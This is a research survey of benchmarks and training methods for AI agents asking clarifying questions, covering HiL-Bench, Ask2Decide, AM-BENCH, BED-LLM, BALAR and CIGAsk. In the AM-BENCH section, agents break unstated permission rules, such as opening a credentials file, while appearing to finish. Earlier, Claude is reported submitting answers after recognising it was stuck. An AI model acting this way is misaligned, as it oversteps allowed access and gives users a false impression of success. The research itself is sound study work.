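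Every model resolved a smaller share of blockers in the software tasks than Claude and Gemini did in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that general engineering practice always offers a plausible default in software, so the agent doesn't recognise that information is missing, whereas an undefined business term in a database task is easier to spot.

Success rates fall more steeply than the rate of questioning because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. The drop in Claude's success rate from 91% to 39% therefore doesn't mean that it overlooked most of what it needed.

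Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models typically formed a wrong belief and acted on it. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though according to the documentation that column did not exist in the production database. Gemini often explored without running the decisive query. When it could ask questions, it ran more queries, but most contained errors.

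Claude's pattern was to recognise that it was stuck and submit an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues found this in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, but that class had only 20 cases, all from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When Claude could ask, it did this in 40% of 20 cases, compared with 35% of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This is weak evidence that the behaviour is peculiar to Claude.

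### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models have since beaten these results. In late May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the best success rate at about 30%. By 22 October, the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. On 5 December, it had three new models above 70, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7.

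| Model | Pass@3, spring 2026 | Leaderboard, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 39.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7 |

The leaderboard's main number is unlabeled but is almost certainly Pass@3. GPT-5.4's 9.7 is close to its earlier Pass@3 of 9 and far from its Ask-F1 of 34, and 79.67% is exactly 239 of 300 tasks. The number therefore measures task completion and isn't comparable with the Ask-F1 scores from April.

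Part of the rise since spring comes from higher scores for existing models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all gained 11 to 15 points, while the two older GPT models hardly changed. Scale Labs gives no explanation for the gains. It is fairer to compare models within the December column, where the best spring model has 41.7% and the leader has 79.7%, still a very large gain in about half a year. The commentary beside the leaderboard is out of date and still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, at 24%.

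Muse Wonder's score falls within the range that the spring models reached with full information, but this doesn't prove that it asks for everything it needs, because its own score with full information may be much higher. Three models had passed 99% by October on a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, the source of the software tasks. The ranking also omits precision and recall for the new models, so it's unclear how many questions Muse Wonder asks to resolve a task's blockers. Developers may also have trained on some of the tasks, deliberately or not, since 200 of the 300 are public.

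### Facts that would change the plan

HiL-Bench treats all blockers as equally important, while Ask2Decide, the workplace planning test from November 2026, measures how much each missing fact matters. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The best plan changes if the agent learns that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but not if it learns that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first because it has the same form and sounds just as important.

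A solver, which is a program that searches for the best plan, calculates the value of each fact *h*. It looks for the plan that does best in its worse case, with or without the fact:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{ without } h),\ \ell(x;\text{ with } h)\}$$

Here *x* is a plan and *ℓ* is its loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If the same plan is best in both cases, Δ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

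Even a fact that affects the outcome is not worth asking about if it would not change the agent's decision. In a task about blending candy, the records contain outdated prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it has a value of 0. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

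Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, using their calibrated simulator, CalOp, to answer the agents' questions. The agents knew that their first plan would count. The last two columns show how many of the useful facts and how many of the twins the agent asked about before submitting that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Average loss, first plan | Average loss when told everything | Useful facts asked about | Twins asked about |
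|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

When told every hidden fact at the start, the models produced unworkable plans in only 5% to 28% of tasks, so missing information caused most of the failures. Three of the models asked about useful facts somewhat more often than about twins. This preference disappeared in a group of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and covered 24% of the useful facts and 21% of the twins. Gemini and DeepSeek asked about slightly more twins than useful facts.

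Ask2Decide's ban on general questions makes every hidden fact harder to find. In a task with many vehicles or staff, an agent can't check each one within 15 messages. But the rule affects useful facts and twins equally, so it doesn't explain why the models hardly distinguished between them. The models could also call a solver, so they could have altered recorded values, checked whether the best plan changed, and asked only about values that changed the plan.

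Scoring only the final plan would have hidden much of this, because the agent could revise a rejected plan twice, and each rejection told it that something was wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and all finished close to 0.44.

### Goals, context and unstated rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared different kinds of gap, using six incomplete versions of each of 48 office and programming tasks. Each incomplete version left the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about permitted actions either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools and controls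 what it sees.

| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
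| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually stopped the agents from finishing, so someone would soon notice the problem. Missing rules hardly affected how often the agents finished, but they broke a rule in every run they completed. A user who looked only at the result would think the agent had done its job. Blaming the agents entirely would be harsh, since nobody had told them the rules, but a careful agent might still have asked before opening a file of credentials.

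Nobody answered the agents' requests for clarification, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited was counted as not having finished. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run with a request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that one request would have supplied everything missing. Even so, the success rate for missing rules rose only to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about permission.

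The harness had a large effect on how often models asked for clarification. On the incomplete tasks, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three, so a low rate of asking can't be a fixed property of the model alone.

### What a low score says about an agent

A model may score poorly because it can't tell which questions would help. GPT-4o-mini's results in InteractComp fit this explanation, since forcing it to ask more questions didn't help. The results for the larger tasks in Ask2Decide also fit, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked many questions there, largely regardless of their value. But this explanation can't fully account for GPT-5's result in InteractComp, because GPT-5's accuracy doubled when it had to ask at least eight questions.

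Overconfidence is a better explanation there, since a model that is already confident in its answer has little reason to ask. The agents in InteractComp reported their confidence in each answer, and GPT-5's confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. When GPT-5 was given the hidden details, the difference fell to 21 points. But overconfidence doesn't fully explain how often models ask. o3 and GPT-4o-mini had similar confidence errors, at 42 and 37 points, yet the share of rounds spent asking was about five times as large for GPT-4o-mini.

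A third possibility is that training has taught models not to interrupt. Trinh and colleagues point out that most coding benchmarks reward a correct result but give no credit for a sensible question, and that training for task completion doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Such a habit would explain why requiring a model to ask, or changing its harness, can affect its behaviour so much. But overconfidence could produce the same pattern. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a model before and after such training, or check whether its reasoning mentions the missing information even when it proceeds without asking.

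Agents interrupt people in real work, though not always to obtain facts. *Ask, Don't Equip*, a case study from November 2026, examined sessions in which a person and a coding agent tried to make low-level code run faster. The agent asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current state. The large improvements came after the person questioned a limit the agent had claimed or directed it to another part of the system, and none came after a message that supplied missing information. A high score for finding blockers would be weak evidence of how well an agent performs in sessions like these.

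The test's own setup can also lower a score. In both HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide, an agent gets nothing for a reasonable but broad question. HiL-Bench also can't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions about a complete request, because every task contains at least three blockers. *CONTRA* (October 2026), a study of coding agents, found that agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions, while an earlier method that looks for disagreement between several draft programs asked many unnecessary ones.

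Real users also keep adding information without being asked. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) criticises tests that only check whether an agent notices a missing detail, because developers often clarify and change their requirements as work proceeds. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions between software engineers and coding agents. About half had one user message, and a third had three or more.

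Slinko and colleagues also split 700 complete software tasks into three successive messages. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but their success rates didn't change consistently. When a user stays involved, an agent's failure to ask a question may therefore only create extra work, because the user supplies the missing fact later. In a single-message session, nobody corrects the agent along the way, so a wrong assumption can go unnoticed until the work is finished or later.

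## What search, prompting and training do for question-asking

A low score on a question-asking test could reflect a fixed limit of the model, a missing procedure or a lack of training. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing and repeating the test. If a program that only picks among the model's own questions raises the score, the model could already write good questions but chose badly among them. If extra training raises the score, the model had not yet learned to ask. A failed remedy is harder to interpret because it may have been a poor fit for the task.

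### Remedies that failed on AR-Bench

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to improve models' performance on AR-Bench's detective cases, situation puzzles and number guessing, mostly with poor results. Detailed human-written instructions made little difference to the puzzles and number games and lowered the scores in the detective cases. Proactive Chain-of-Thought, a prompt that has the model analyse what is unclear before it asks, brought only a marginal gain in the situation puzzles. Zhou and colleagues think the prompt improves single steps but gives the model no overall plan.

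Tree of Thoughts, a search method, has the model propose several questions, ranks them and continues from the best. The weak point was the ranking, which in the situation puzzles depended on whether the reply was "yes", although a "no" can rule out just as much. Llama-3.1-70B scored 52 on these puzzles with the search and 54 without it. Search improved the process score most in number guessing, where a program could check each guess exactly. But even a perfect ranking is limited to the questions the model proposes, and many of those were poor.

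Zhou and colleagues also trained models on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had produced with this search. They labelled a question good if it raised the process score and bad if it didn't. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the good examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer good examples to bad ones. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning guessed none of the secret numbers, and the model trained with DPO did worse than the model without this training in the situation puzzles and number guessing.

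The labels are a likely cause. In number guessing, the process score rewards closeness to the secret, so a first guess that shares no digit with it is labeled bad, even though the reply rules out most of the possibilities. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, was also weak and had not found any secret numbers in its ordinary test.

Uncertainty of Thoughts, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates possible answers and follow-up questions several steps ahead and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with this method than with a plain prompt. The method needs a list of possible solutions and a way to eliminate some after each reply, and these requirements can be hard to meet. Number guessing has 5,040 possible solutions, a situation puzzle has no limit on them, and a suspect's reply in a detective case rarely rules anyone out for certain.

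### Choosing a question step by step

Methods of this kind do much better when the model can list plausible solutions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative experiments, to play Twenty Questions. Suppose the target is a celebrity, and the questioner knows that he is male and was born in the 20th century. Each round then has five steps:

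1. The model lists people who might fit, such as Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Banksy. It checks each one against every earlier answer and drops those that conflict. The rest count as equally likely.
2. The model proposes several questions that could divide the list.
3. For each question and each person, the model estimates the probability that the answer would be "yes".
4. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain.
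5. The questioner asks the question with the highest gain and adds the reply to the record.

For *N* people, the calculation in step 4 is:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H_b\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} p_n\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H_b(p_n)$$

Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the probability of a "yes" if person *n* is the target, and *H<sub>b</sub>* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply, and the second is how much of that uncertainty would remain if the questioner knew who the target was.

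Suppose the list has four people, two of them European, and the model predicts each person's birthplace with certainty. Asking whether the target is European then has a first term of 1 bit and a second term of 0, so the gain is 1 bit. If the questioner instead asks whether the target prefers thrash metal to death metal, the model assigns a 50% probability to each answer for every person. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the gain is 0. A method that ignores the second term would rate the two questions equally.

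Choudhury and colleagues compared BED-LLM with three baselines. Direct prompting asks the model for an informative question, and the second baseline has it reason in writing first. The third, Split, picks the question that divides the list most evenly, on the assumption that every person has a definite answer. Choudhury and colleagues regard Uncertainty of Thoughts as a variant of Split. The table shows the percentage of 100 targets per category that two of the six models identified.

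| Model | Category | Direct prompting | Written reasoning | Split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Animals | 45 | 62 | 83 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | Celebrities | 45 | 63 | 63 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | Things | 34 | 49 | 40 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Animals | 8 | 19 | 49 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Celebrities | 10 | 16 | 35 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Things | 10 | 10 | 12 | 26 |

Averaged over all six models and three categories, Split scored 25 percentage points higher than direct prompting, and BED-LLM scored 15 points higher than Split. Unlike direct prompting, Split and BED-LLM both discard candidates that contradict earlier replies. Split's gain over direct prompting therefore combines better questions with better use of the answers, while BED-LLM's gain over Split comes from its choice of questions.

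Two variations suggest that GPT-4o lacked a procedure more than it lacked knowledge. It identified 70% of the animals when it judged for itself which of the same proposed questions was most informative, compared with 93% when the program calculated each question's information gain. Without the check against earlier answers, it identified only 25%, fewer than with direct prompting.

BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different language model answered the questions. It also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users, each of whom answered five multiple-choice questions about their taste. A version that ignored the second term did no better than direct prompting on this task, probably because people's tastes make many answers hard to predict.

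### Three aids for Battleship

Grand and colleagues separated the choice of questions from the use of the answers in their Battleship game, where the questioner can fire at a square or ask about the hidden ships. They built three aids, all based on their program for sampling possible boards:

- The question aid has the model propose up to ten questions and asks the one with the highest expected information gain.
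- The move aid fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
- The decision aid compares firing now with asking first. If the best shot has a 40% chance of a hit now and would have a 50% chance after the question, the aid takes 5% off the later figure, gets 47.5%, and asks.

The question aid nearly eliminated questions whose answers the model already had, cutting them from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. But it raised Llama-4-Scout's targeting score by only 0.026 and GPT-4o's by only 0.021. With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. Both then beat GPT-5, which scored 0.716 without aids, in 67% of comparisons on the same boards. Llama-4-Scout did this at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

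Most of Llama-4-Scout's improvement came from better shooting, since firing at the square most likely to be a hit, without asking any questions, scores 0.614. Questions and good timing account for about 0.15 of the improvement. That is still several times the gain from better questions when the model had to interpret the answers itself. Llama-4-Scout could propose useful questions, but it lacked a reliable way to choose between them and turn the replies into moves.

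GPT-5 gained little from the question aid or the move aid, which suggests it already did something similar when it reasoned. It still had room to improve, since both weaker models overtook it when given the full set of aids. Grand and colleagues didn't test the decision aid on GPT-5 because of the cost, so it's unclear whether GPT-5's weakness was in deciding when to ask.

The question and move aids also raised success rates in *Guess Who?*, where players identify a character by features such as age and clothing. GPT-4o's rate rose from 61.7% to 90.0% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30.0% to 72.4%. In both games, a programmer can write down every possible situation. Nobody can do that for a patient's medical history or a company's unwritten rules, so Grand and colleagues suggest that a model would have to learn a description of the possible situations instead. The aids also assume that 10% of answers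 are wrong, which the researchers chose to match GPT-5's error rate when it answers the questions.

### When nobody can list the answers

BALAR, from May 2026, is designed for problems like those that Uncertainty of Thoughts failed on. Before the session, the language model lists several unknown factors and a few possible values for each. For a patient with headaches, one factor might be the pattern, which could be acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". It also writes a set of questions and labels, in the same way, how well each possible reply would fit each value. A program turns the labels into probabilities, picks the question that should reveal the most about the factors, and updates the probabilities after each reply.

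If the prepared questions aren't expected to reduce uncertainty enough in the remaining rounds, BALAR adds another factor and new questions about it. Suppose uncertainty has to fall by 3 bits, ten rounds are left, and the best remaining question is expected to reduce it by 0.2 bits. Ten such questions would reduce it by at most about 2 bits, so BALAR would look for another factor.

BALAR scores questions by their information about the factors rather than the final answer. This helps when two facts matter only in combination, such as the free days of two people who want to meet, because each question then gets credit on its own. But a question about an irrelevant factor can score just as high.

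Echarghaoui and colleagues compared BALAR with Uncertainty of Thoughts, Tree of Thoughts, Proactive Chain-of-Thought and a prompt with worked examples on AR-Bench. With Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR beat the best of these by relative margins of 14.6% in the detective cases and 38.5% in the situation puzzles. The low scores on AR-Bench were therefore partly due to the methods Zhou and colleagues tried. On iCraft-MD, a set of 140 medical cases, BALAR scored 73.6%, which was 30.5% better than the best baseline. The model scored 83.6% when given full information.

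The headline gains are somewhat inflated, because Echarghaoui and colleagues chose BALAR's best settings using the same cases they report results on. When they chose the settings on half the cases and tested on the other half, BALAR stayed ahead in four of six comparisons. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, BALAR didn't beat the baselines in the situation puzzles even at its best settings, perhaps because that model handled the structured prompts badly.

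Replacing parts of BALAR shows which of them matter. A version that asked fewer questions correctly diagnosed 67.9% of the iCraft-MD cases. Accuracy fell to 52.1% when it picked questions at random, to 61.4% when the language model picked them, and to 58.6% when it couldn't add factors. With 140 cases, the 6.5-point advantage over the language model's own picks could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B also answered the questions throughout, so the results don't show how well BALAR would work with a different answerer or a real patient.

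### Rewards for finding what is missing

Programs like these make many extra calls to a language model in every round. Training takes more computation at the start, but the model can then ask better questions by itself. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench, where each task contains three to five blockers. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind.

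The agent gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also gets a final bonus equal to the share of blockers it has asked about. An agent that asks one question about each of four blockers, and no others, gets 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2 points. Twenty additional useless questions would reduce that to 0.2.

These values make speculative questions worthwhile. With four blockers, identifying a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question raises the score on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of identifying one. A developer who has to answer the questions might prefer a stricter rule.

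Training improved the precision and coverage of the model's questions. The model also succeeded at more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on finishing them. Training only on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and training only on software tasks improved results on database tasks, though by smaller amounts. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

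The transfer is good evidence that the model did not merely memorise database terms, but part of it could have a simpler explanation. Both kinds of task use the same answerer and design, and every task contains blockers, so a model could learn that tasks of this type always lack some information and ask more questions on all of them. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it on tasks with no missing information, where it should ask no questions.

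### AskBench's checklist rewards

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with AskBench's checklists, then tested it on some complete tasks. During training, a question before the last turn scores 1 point if it covers the whole checklist, 0.8 if it covers part of it and −0.8 if it covers none of it, while an answer before the last turn scores −2. On the last turn, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and another question −2.

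One version of the model was trained on questions with missing details and another on questions with false claims. The table shows the first version's results on AskBench's shortened exam questions and on a version of QuestBench's mathematics problems.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskBench, missing details | Right answers | 33.2% | 61.5% |
| AskBench, missing details | Checklist completed | 21.4% | 67.9% |
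| AskBench, missing details | Needless questions | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| QuestBench mathematics | Right answers | 32.0% | 53.9% |
| QuestBench mathematics | Checklist completed | 37.9% | 83.5% |
| QuestBench mathematics | Needless questions | 0.5% | 9.7% |

A prompt to ask first and then answer produced correct answers to 49.1% of the AskBench questions. Prompting can therefore achieve a good part of the gain, but training added more.

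Training also led the model to ask unnecessary questions on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents. The trained model asked questions on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but it carried out only 62.5% of the clear ones without asking, down from 100%. The percentages fit a test of just 17 vague and 8 clear tasks, which would mean it questioned three clear requests. The reward may be responsible because, as printed, it deducts 2 points for any answer before the last turn, even if no information is still missing.

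Other results suggest that the training changed more than the questions the model asks. The version trained on false claims answered 99.2% of the complete medical exam questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for the original model and 94.3% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 30.9% to 78.1%. These gains are larger than a small model should get from learning to correct a user's errors.

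Right answers may have increased because the model learned to write answers that the judge accepts, since the same judge model gave the rewards in training and the scores in the test. Zhao and colleagues' checks with other judges suggested that the verdicts on final answers were stable, which counts against this explanation. The training questions might also have overlapped with the tests. These possibilities make the rise in right answers weaker evidence of better questioning than the rise in completed checklists.

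### Did the reply help?

CIGAsk, from September 2026, doesn't need a checklist. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to how much the reply helps another model reach the right answer. This other model is a fixed copy that training doesn't change. It estimates the probability of the right answer *y*\* twice, once with the reply *u* in the record *h* and once without it:

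$$\text{Gain} = \log P(y^* \mid h \text{ with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid h \text{ without } u)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores 0.33 points.

One test question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asks for more context, gets the original question back in other words, and answers wrongly. The trained model asks which period the user means, is told 2019, and picks the right figure. The formula gives the first exchange almost no credit because the reply adds no new information.

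A second reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous one or for asking about a clear one. Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards and tested it on PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial tables and texts, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. "Answer score" is the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1.

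| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Neither extra reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Reward for helpful replies only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Reward for when to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned version was trained on example dialogues with clarifying questions but never asked one in the test. The reward for when to ask caused most of the change in how often the model asked, and the reward for helpful replies made its questions more useful.

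Even the best version asked many needless questions. It asked for clarification on 26% of the clear requests in PACIFIC, and since only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the requests it queried were clear. The same training worked better on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

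CIGAsk also improved results on two other question sets, but Li, Wu and Meng retrained the model for each one. This shows that the training method works on different material, but not that a trained model's skill transfers from one kind of material to another. A more direct test used two sets of general-knowledge questions that the model had never trained on. It answered them about as well as the original model did, and it asked questions of its own on only 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, so the training hadn't made it ask indiscriminately.

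The answer score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. It was almost the same with Qwen2.5-7B (0.783) as with GPT-4o, but fell to 0.677 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Li, Wu and Meng checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that the 3B simulator's reply matched what the user had meant in only one, while the 7B simulator's matched in all eight. Even a good question does little to raise the score if the reply is wrong. The researchers leave training with real people's replies to future work.

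### Learning from the calculation

Training can also teach a model to imitate the choices of a program like BALAR. Echarghaoui and colleagues used BALAR's sessions with Qwen2.5-32B to train Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on half of the iCraft-MD patients, tested on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. The trained Llama model asked 25 questions per patient, and then either it or Qwen2.5-32B picked the diagnosis or treatment.

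| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Right, Qwen answers | Right, Llama answers | Different questions out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 52.9% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.9% | 63.5% | 5.1 |
| DPO | 74.8% | 62.9% | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.6% | 63.9% | 6.9 |

Fine-tuning and DPO helped the same model here, though they had mostly failed with AR-Bench's examples. The teacher was better this time, and DPO's labels reflected expected information instead of closeness to the solution. The gains may simply come from less repetition, since most of the untrained model's 25 questions were repeats (last column).

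The first row also casts doubt on BALAR's advantage on iCraft-MD. BALAR's reported lead implies that the best baseline with Qwen2.5-32B scored about 56%. In the first row, Qwen2.5-32B scored 67.5% using repetitive questions asked by an untrained small model. The prompts differed, but Qwen2.5-32B can evidently do much better without BALAR than that baseline did.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, July 2026) built BED-LLM's calculation into the training of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models played Twenty Questions and earned rewards for the expected information gain of each question and for identifying the target within the next few rounds. At first they rarely named a specific target, so Hartmann and colleagues started training with only the reward for identifying the target and added the information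 reward later.

The trained 7B model identified more than twice as many animals and plants as the original, but the 14B model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run. With the 14B model, BED-LLM did substantially worse on animals than direct prompting, although it had never lowered a score in Choudhury and colleagues' own tests. BED-LLM's benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the details of the set-up.

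Hartmann and colleagues also tested the trained 7B model on MediQ's medical consultations. It had no medical training, but it got better at seeking information there too. This is a harder test of transfer than HiL-Bench's, because a consultation differs from a guessing game in its subject and the kinds of reply the questioner gets. But they report this transfer only for the 7B model, which had also gained far more than the 14B model in the game.
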